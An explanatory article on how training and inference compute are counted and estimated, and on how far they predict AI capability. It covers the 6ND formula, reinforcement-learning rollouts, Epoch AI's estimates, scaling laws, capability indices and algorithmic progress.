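# Training compute, inference compute and the measurement of AI progress

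## The two kinds of compute and the three questions asked of them

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer carries out. A developer uses compute to make an AI model (training), and whoever runs the finished model uses more for every answer (inference). Researchers, investors and regulators treat both quantities as indicators of AI progress, partly because capability has no natural unit. For years, most people who wanted a single number chose training compute. Systems released since late 2024 can use extra inference to improve their answers on a scale that earlier ones could not, so training compute now leaves out much of what determines whether a system can do a task, and at what price.

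### The basic vocabulary

Most of the models discussed here are language models. A language model reads text as a string of *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the string and repeating the calculation. The calculation uses the model's *parameters*, or weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the others. Training adjusts these numbers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) takes a trillion as a typical parameter count for a model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

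A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of calculation, while the similar abbreviation FLOPS measures speed, in operations per second. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run it knows of.

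The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train models in stages. In *pre-training*, the model processes a very large amount of text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters wherever the model's predictions are poor. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. The most relevant form here is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own attempts at a task and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the good ones. A program can check these attempts in mathematics and code. *Deployment* follows, when the developer makes the model available to its own staff or to customers. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and benchmark scores are the usual measure used for capability.

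### One-off costs and per-use costs

If a training run costs $100 million, it adds $100 to the cost of each answer when the model produces a million answers, and one cent when it produces ten billion. The cost of running the model stays about the same per answer, because the ten-billionth answer takes about as much calculation as the first one of the same length. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training and inference to the initial fixed cost and the operating expenses of any large project. It also notes that many AI companies charge for output by the token, so the price roughly follows the compute used.

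Ord adds training and inference compute over a model's lifetime, as the sum of pre-training, post-training and deployment. For a GPT-4-level model (in round numbers, 10¹³ tokens of training text and 1,000 tokens per answer), deployment compute overtakes pre-training compute after about ten billion answers. He leaves out constant factors, so this figure is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, but he understands that commercial frontier systems, the most capable of their day, usually pass that point. A model that writes 100,000 tokens per answer would reach it after about a hundred million answers.

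Training compute and inference compute also depend on each other. In Ord's simplified calculation, each parameter is used in training and again for every output token, so a larger model needs more compute for every token it generates. Developers who expect heavy use therefore train a smaller model on more text than would minimize training compute alone. The savings during deployment make up for the extra training compute, so a large training figure can reflect a choice to reduce inference compute.

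### Inference inside training

Inference also happens before release. In reinforcement learning, the model must generate attempts before they can be rewarded, and this is technically inference because the network runs without changing its parameters. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that pre-training uses fixed data, whereas each reinforcement learning update changes the model, so developers must keep generating new attempts and cannot simply reuse the old ones.

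Generating answers can take most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, the reinforcement-learning stage used about five times as much compute for generating answers as for updating weights in the model with 32 billion parameters, and about fourteen times as much in the one with 7 billion. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and in the larger model's run the machines that update the weights spent 75% of their time waiting for them. The ratios are based on how busy the chips were, not on a count of FLOP. The team also suspects that its hardware layout for the larger model was wasteful, so another laboratory's figures could be quite different. In *History Rhymes* (2025), with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 84% of reinforcement-learning time for a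 coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. The share passed 95% when the limit rose to 32,000 or more.

All of this is training compute. It is used to produce the weights, and the developer pays for it once, however many people use the model afterwards.

An older system, AlphaGo Zero, used inference both in training and in play. DeepMind described it in 2017, and it learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. As Ord recounts it, a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead through possible moves, and the developers then trained the network to predict what the search had found. The trained network with search had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, while the world's best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Without search during play, it reached 3,055, roughly the level of a professional. The search during training had built that much skill into the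 weights, but the other 2,130 points required more inference at every move.

### One task and a whole company

"Inference compute" on its own means the amount used for one task. It does not mean a company's total inference capacity, which can grow while the amount per task stays the same. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes two ways a developer can use a growing inference budget. The developer can use more compute on a single task to do it better, or keep the amount per task fixed and do more tasks. The two uses compete for the same chips. Ord points out that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task, its developer can run it on only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready.

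Aggregate compute figures are a poor guide to how much compute went into training any one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million). Reported figures suggest that the company split its compute that year about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024 research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced released models. Aggregate figures are relevant to whether supply can keep up with use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* compares worldwide inference capacity with demand for tokens and forecasts a shortage soon if present trends continue.

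### Why training compute came first

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, named compute, data and algorithms as the three factors behind progress and studied compute because it was the "most readily quantified". Across 123 milestone systems, they found that training compute had doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since. Training compute was also a convenient indicator because each model has a single figure, which is fixed once training ends and which outsiders can often estimate. Models also tended to improve as training compute rose. Leaving out inference did little harm when, as Ord recalls, a dollar a day bought everyone the same quality of AI assistance. Regulators adopted training compute for their legal thresholds, and *Beyond Training* (2026) still describes current compute governance as "a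 governance of training".

OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, changed this. It is a *reasoning model*, which means it has been trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. On a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts. Two people using the same model could now get quite different performance from it, depending on how much compute they used to run it.

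The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, rather than from model size alone. Ord thought in early 2025 that pre-training might have topped out at about the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 suggests that total training compute has kept growing, but that total includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether pre-training compute has grown too.

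### Three questions and an invented pair of models

Once spending on training and spending on use can both buy capability, "how advanced is this model?" breaks up into narrower questions.

1. *How much went into making the model?* The answer is a number of FLOP.
2. *What does a task cost at a set reliability?* The answer is a sum of money, and it means nothing until someone specifies the task and how often the system must succeed at it. Reliability is the probability of completing a given task. A benchmark average can hide it, since a score of 50% fits a model that always solves half the tasks and also one that solves every task half the time.
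3. *How much better does the same model get if its user spends more on running it?* The answer is a curve. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, which tests frontier models for the British government, now describes capability itself in these terms, as "not a single score but a curve over test-time compute" (test-time compute being another name for inference compute).

These questions concern quantities that need not change together. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

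An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. Alder, an older model, took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Birch, a newer one, took 10²⁶. Users want them to fix a certain kind of software fault. At its normal setting, Alder writes a short answer that costs $1 and is correct one time in ten. Birch reasons at length, and its answer costs $3 and is correct six times in ten. If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct fix at no cost, the expected cost per correct fix is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, which is $10 for Alder and $5 for Birch.

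Birch, the newer model, used a quarter of the training compute, costs three times as much per attempt and costs half as much per correct result. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would conclude that Birch was a less capable model, and a buyer who compared prices per attempt would stay with Alder. Birch's cost advantage grows if the user wants a 90% chance of getting a fix. The user then has to budget $22 for 22 attempts with Alder, or $9 for three attempts with Birch.

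The remaining question concerns what happens when the user changes the amount spent on each attempt:

| Spent on one attempt | Alder succeeds | Alder, cost per success | Birch succeeds | Birch, cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | $10.00 | 8% | $12.50 |
| $3 | 12% | $25.00 | 60% | $5.00 |
| $9 | 12% | $75.00 | 75% | $12.00 |

With a limit of $1, Birch often runs out of budget before it reaches an answer, and a benchmark with that limit would rank it below Alder. At $3, Birch ranks above Alder. Alder gains almost nothing from longer attempts, and its user would do better to buy three separate $1 attempts, which together have a 27% chance of producing a fix. Birch is most capable at $9, but a correct result then costs more than twice what it does at $3.

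Parts of this pattern have appeared in real models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. That comparison covers only training, so it doesn't show which model was cheaper to use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of budgets more broadly, running up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks with token limits far above the usual ones. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with one tight limit can understate their progress. The size of the effect varied considerably between benchmarks.

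The ranking in the invented case also depends on the task. At their normal settings, Alder fixes an easier fault half the time and Birch fixes it 95% of the time. A correct result then costs $2 from Alder and about $3.16 from Birch, so Alder, the older model, is again cheaper.

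## How training compute is counted and how well it is known

Unlike the invented models Alder and Birch, real models often come without exact training compute figures, so outsiders have to estimate them, and even developers have to decide what to include. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes two main methods. One calculates the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The other calculates it from the chips used, their speed and the length of the run. Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has the necessary details, because the second usually requires an assumption about how efficiently the chips were used.

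### Counting the operations

When a language model processes a token, it uses nearly every parameter once, multiplying an incoming number by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. This calculation is called the *forward pass*, and a trained model runs only forward passes when it answers a question.

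Training adds a *backward pass*, which works out how the error in the model's prediction would change if each parameter changed slightly. The calculation moves back through the network one layer at a time. At each parameter it needs two results: how the error depends on the parameter itself, so that the algorithm can adjust it, and how the error depends on the number that came in, so that the calculation can continue to the layer before. Each result takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, which brings the backward pass to about 4N. The two passes together cost 6N per token, and for D training tokens the total is

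C ≈ 6ND.

If the developer trains on the same text more than once, D includes every pass. Adjusting the parameters adds little compute, because it happens only once for each large batch of tokens.

The formula is an approximation. For example, Epoch AI went layer by layer through the network in *Attention Is All You Need* and calculated 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. With all 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, almost 40% more. Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in tables where the model looks up values without multiplying. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. These tables are a much smaller part of a modern large model.

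In a *mixture-of-experts* model, much of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. N therefore has to be the number of *active* parameters, meaning those used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. With about 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is eighteen times too high.

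For a model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose a user then gives the finished model a long programming job, in which it reads and writes 5 million tokens. The job takes only forward passes, at 2N per token:

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁶) = 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

About 9 million such jobs therefore use as much compute as the training run. With T tokens per job, the ratio is 6ND / 2NT, or 3D/T. The number of parameters, N, cancels out, so a model ten times as large with the same training data would need the same number of jobs to match its training compute. The factor of three is one of the constants that Ord left out of his estimate for a GPT-4-level model. Including it would raise his estimate from ten billion answers to thirty billion.

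Both calculations leave out part of the compute used by *attention*, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This part involves no parameters, and it grows with the amount of text the model has in view. The size of the omission can be calculated from Epoch AI's formulas for single layers. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each with 64 attention units that work on 128 numbers apiece, this part of attention takes as much compute as everything else once about 53,000 tokens precede the current one. If the programming job kept 100,000 tokens in view on average, it would take nearly three times the compute given above, and about 3 million jobs would use as much as the training run.

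### Working back from the chips, or from the scores

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the running time in seconds and the *utilisation*, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and in 2022 Sevilla and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models.

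An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, the 70-billion-parameter run would need about 184,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips for 18 days. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the length of the run, but not the utilisation, would estimate between 4.7 × 10²⁴ and 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a small error by the standards of this field.

Other gaps in the record cause larger errors. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so the estimate depends on the number format. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on one chip without giving the format, and Epoch AI says this could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training on it. *Final training runs account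 for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. For the same chip time, the appendix range implies between a fifth and a half as many operations as the main-text range.

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For a Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the method gave 2.0 × 10²⁵,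 about three times the actual figure. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, because their scores also depend on inference compute. The estimates also cannot be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that it does.

### What belongs in the total

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines the usual measure as the operations "required to train the final version of the system", which excludes failed runs and experiments. In practice, Epoch AI adds pre-training and post-training compute without weighting them and excludes supporting work such as generating synthetic data. Other counts and laws differ in what they include. What was included used to matter little, because pre-training made up 90–99% of the total.

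Reinforcement-learning attempts, or *rollouts*, count toward total training compute. Generating each token takes 2N operations, as in ordinary use, and training on it takes another 6N. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, but it can still take most of the chip time, as it did for Olmo 3. Counting operations and counting chip-hours can therefore give very different estimates of this stage's size.

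Post-training compute has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every four months, but that this pace was unlikely to last much more than a year. At that pace, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. No figures have come to light on how far this growth went in the closed models of 2026.

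*Distillation* trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", which raises the question of whether to count the teacher's compute. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model is a student, and its teacher has 405 billion parameters and trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the teacher over all the text once, to produce the outputs for the student, takes another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the teacher's own training brings the total to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly nine times the figure for the student alone. Each total is correct for a different question, and the last is harder to define when a teacher has several students. Meta used distillation to train the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

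Counting the compute used for synthetic data involves similar choices. Epoch AI estimates that using OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pre-training budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Models can also filter and grade training data, or build practice environments, as Moonshot's did for Kimi K2. A developer may also train a *reward model* to score attempts during reinforcement learning, which may take millions of sample answers. The usual totals leave out this compute as well.

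Experiments are the largest omission from counts of training compute. Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the last two being much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. All three shares are uncertain. The OpenAI figure relies on press reports of investor documents, and about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from a single video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending.

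### Estimates for individual models

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and another 22 that it could not rule out. A few of its estimates show how much the evidence varies:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and length of run | Low precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Developer's remarks on cost | Low precision |
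| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time, company statements | High precision |

The database's documentation gives a 90% interval for each confidence level, with a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". A factor of 31 would put Claude Opus 4 anywhere from about 5 × 10²⁴ to almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though Epoch AI's notes on the model suggest a narrower range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The grades are also judgments, and the documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that typically counts as "speculative", while the table grades it "likely".

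Developers sometimes disclose just enough to narrow the range of plausible training compute. According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic told one writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not "a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from comments like these.

### Growth at the frontier

The growth rate is better known than most of the individual figures, because random errors partly cancel across many models and an error that changes every figure by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The uncertainty compounds, so that over five years fourfold annual growth multiplies compute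 by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by almost 7,800. The interval also doesn't account for changes in which developers publish enough to be counted.

The growth comes from more chips, better chips and longer runs. Training costs have risen more slowly than compute, by 3.5 times a year, because each dollar buys more computation each year. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year. It argues that runs longer than roughly nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

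The trend describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some larger models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat them.

### GPT-5 and the models after it

Earlier numbered generations of OpenAI's GPT models each used around 100 times as much training compute as their predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such step would have meant about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5. But Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

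Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning training offered more improvement per dollar. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training give about the same overall performance as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for, since Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for a GPT-5.

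Whether GPT-5 appears to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5 depends on the estimate for GPT-4.5. The benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI has also estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which at 35% utilisation would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put GPT-5 at around a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, or about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the benchmark estimate for GPT-4.5 but below the hardware range. The hardware evidence deserves more weight because Epoch AI says it knows more about GPT-4.5's cluster and running time than about its FLOP, so GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

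The comparison also applies only to the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 likely took more compute in total. And if a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, counting that model's training compute could reverse the order.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The GPUs were newer than the H100s used for GPT-4.5, so the forecast looks right unless the run was short or inefficient. The chip count alone is not enough to calculate the FLOP used. On the same chips,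 a run of 150 days at 40% utilisation involves ten times as many operations as one of 30 days at 20%, and OpenAI has not disclosed the run's length or utilisation.

There is no known reliable FLOP estimate for GPT-6 Astra or the other leading closed models of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the benchmark results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that the model took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which he based on Anthropic's overall compute supply. The analysis notes that this is roughly what the long-run trend would predict, and that it found no reliable estimates for recent models. The trend now rests partly on such guesses, so they can't be used as evidence that it has continued. Epoch AI still knows of no training run larger than Grok 4's, but developers that disclose nothing may have done larger ones.

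### Input, investment and their limits

A training-compute figure is most useful as a measure of what a developer put into a model. Developers roughly settle the amount before training starts, an auditor can check it afterwards, and it is roughly comparable between companies that count the same stages. It can also be used to estimate cost. At 40% utilisation, the 70-billion-parameter run takes 4.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $6.6 million to $13 million at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. If the developer's budget resembled those of the three companies they studied, the research and development compute behind the model would have cost four to ten times as much as the run.

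A model's training compute doesn't show how capable the model is. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning added a fifth to the compute used to train R1-Zero and raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 10% to 71%. An increase of a fifth is negligible next to the error in compute estimates for closed models, which can be wrong by a factor of ten.

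## How far training compute predicts capability

Training compute is a far better predictor of how well a language model predicts text than of what the model can do. Researchers have studied the relationship between compute and text prediction since 2020. Using that relationship to predict capability takes several more steps, each with its own sources of error.

### Scaling laws

Training lowers a model's *loss*, its average penalty for poor predictions. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described a power law between training compute and loss, in which every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. They also concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,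 attributes this advice to the researchers' method of extrapolating from the early part of many training runs, which biased the result towards large models with too little training.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised earlier advice on how to divide training compute between model size and data. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. So two models from the same developer could have the same training compute and clearly different capability.

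The scaling law they fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and from finite data, and their sum is the *reducible loss*. The constants come from fitting the formula to many small training runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of initial values and keeps the best result.

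Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For a fixed compute budget, C ≈ 6ND, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The two terms then stay in the same ratio as the budget grows, so halving the reducible loss means halving both. This takes 7.7 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.34)) and 11.9 times as many tokens (2^(1/0.28)). Compute is proportional to their product, so it has to grow about 90 times. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that takes almost three years.

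The figure of 90 is less certain than the derivation suggests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), a new fit to 217 of the training runs gives exponents of about 0.35 and 0.46. With these exponents, the same calculation gives 33 times the compute. Each of the 217 runs used less than 10²¹ FLOP, while Grok 4 used about 500,000 times that amount. Both figures also assume the best split between parameters and data, usually taken to be about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers deliberately use more tokens per parameter when they want a model that is cheaper to run, and the 70-billion-parameter example in the previous section has more than 200.

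### From loss to benchmark scores

On most benchmarks, the score follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. It can't rise above 100%, so it can't keep climbing at a steady rate, and most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. A weak model answers only the easiest few, and extra compute adds little at first. Once the model reaches the difficulty of most of the questions, each tenfold increase in compute lets it answer many more of them. The score levels off when only the hardest questions are left, along with some that have faulty answer keys.

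Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how benchmark scores vary with training compute across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They convert each score y to *log-odds*, ln(y/(1 − y)), which turns a standard S-curve into a straight line. For models from the same period and the same developer, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. This would raise a score from 5% to 10%, from 50% to 69% or from 90% to 95%. The same increase in compute can therefore appear to produce much more progress on one benchmark than on another, depending on the starting score.

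The slope may be lower for the largest models. When Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers in half by training compute, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the lower half, enough to go from 50% to 75%, but only 0.47 in the upper half, enough to go from 50% to 61%. Each half has only 61 models, and many of the compute figures for large closed models are rough estimates, so the difference may not be real. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted benchmark scores about as well as an S-curve.

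### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark separates models well only along the steep part of its curve, so no single benchmark can follow progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many of them. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, resembles *item-response theory*, a statistical technique for comparing people who have answered different test questions. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

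score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The researchers fit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took none of the same benchmarks, as long as other models link them. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers give WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The public index rescales these numbers and adds new results as they come in.

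Item-response theory normally uses the result on every question, but Epoch AI often has only a benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight in the index. A single number also can't show where a model is strong or weak. Claude models do better on coding, and worse on identifying places from images, than their overall capability predicts. The benchmark scores also come from tests with different inference budgets, so a reasoning model's place on the scale depends partly on how much compute its testers allowed.

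The fit uses no information about training compute, yet capability turns out to rise roughly in a straight line with its logarithm:

C_m = k ln(F_m) + b.

Here F_m is the model's training compute, k is the return to extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers used the three families of Meta's Llama models with enough data. The models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

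### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data since a reference year. If reaching a given result now takes a tenth of the compute it took with 2023 methods, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 terms.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 show how much the multiplier can matter. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units higher on the capability scale, and with k at 0.168, closing that gap with an unchanged recipe would take about 520 times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-5 probably used about five times GPT-4's compute, so the remaining factor of about 100 has to come from better algorithms and data, and from GPT-5's longer reasoning when it answers. The estimate of 520 is very sensitive to k. It rises to 6,300 with the lowest value from the Llama families, 0.12, and falls to 190 with the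 highest, 0.20.

There are two main ways to estimate how fast the multiplier grows. The direct method tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a chosen level of performance. The other fits capability against compute across many models and attributes the improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods. Mertens and colleagues, for example, found that models from the last part of their period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first part with the same compute and developer. Since a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a 0.79 increase in log-odds, this improvement is equivalent to using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times the compute.

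Published estimates differ widely:

| Estimate | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Frontier models, with k from the Llama families | 6× (1–50×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct method | Least compute at each level of capability | 10× median (2–400×) |
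| Direct method with another index | Models from 2023 to 2025 | 16× median, about 60× weighted average |

The estimate by Ho and colleagues, often rounded to 3×, comes from a halving time of 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes this halving time in a comparison of such estimates. The index in the last row is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

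Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. *Frontier* progress is how much further the best developers could get with the same compute. *Catch-up* progress is how little compute someone needs to match an existing model, and it is usually faster because followers can learn from the leader's outputs and know that the goal is achievable. The direct method measures catch-up, and an inefficient leader can distort the result. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 on the Artificial Analysis index about a week after Grok 3 came out, with an estimated 7% of the training compute, but algorithms did not become 13 times more efficient in that week. Likewise, GPT-5's fivefold compute saving over Grok 4, about a month later, would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, if it were repeated every month for a year.

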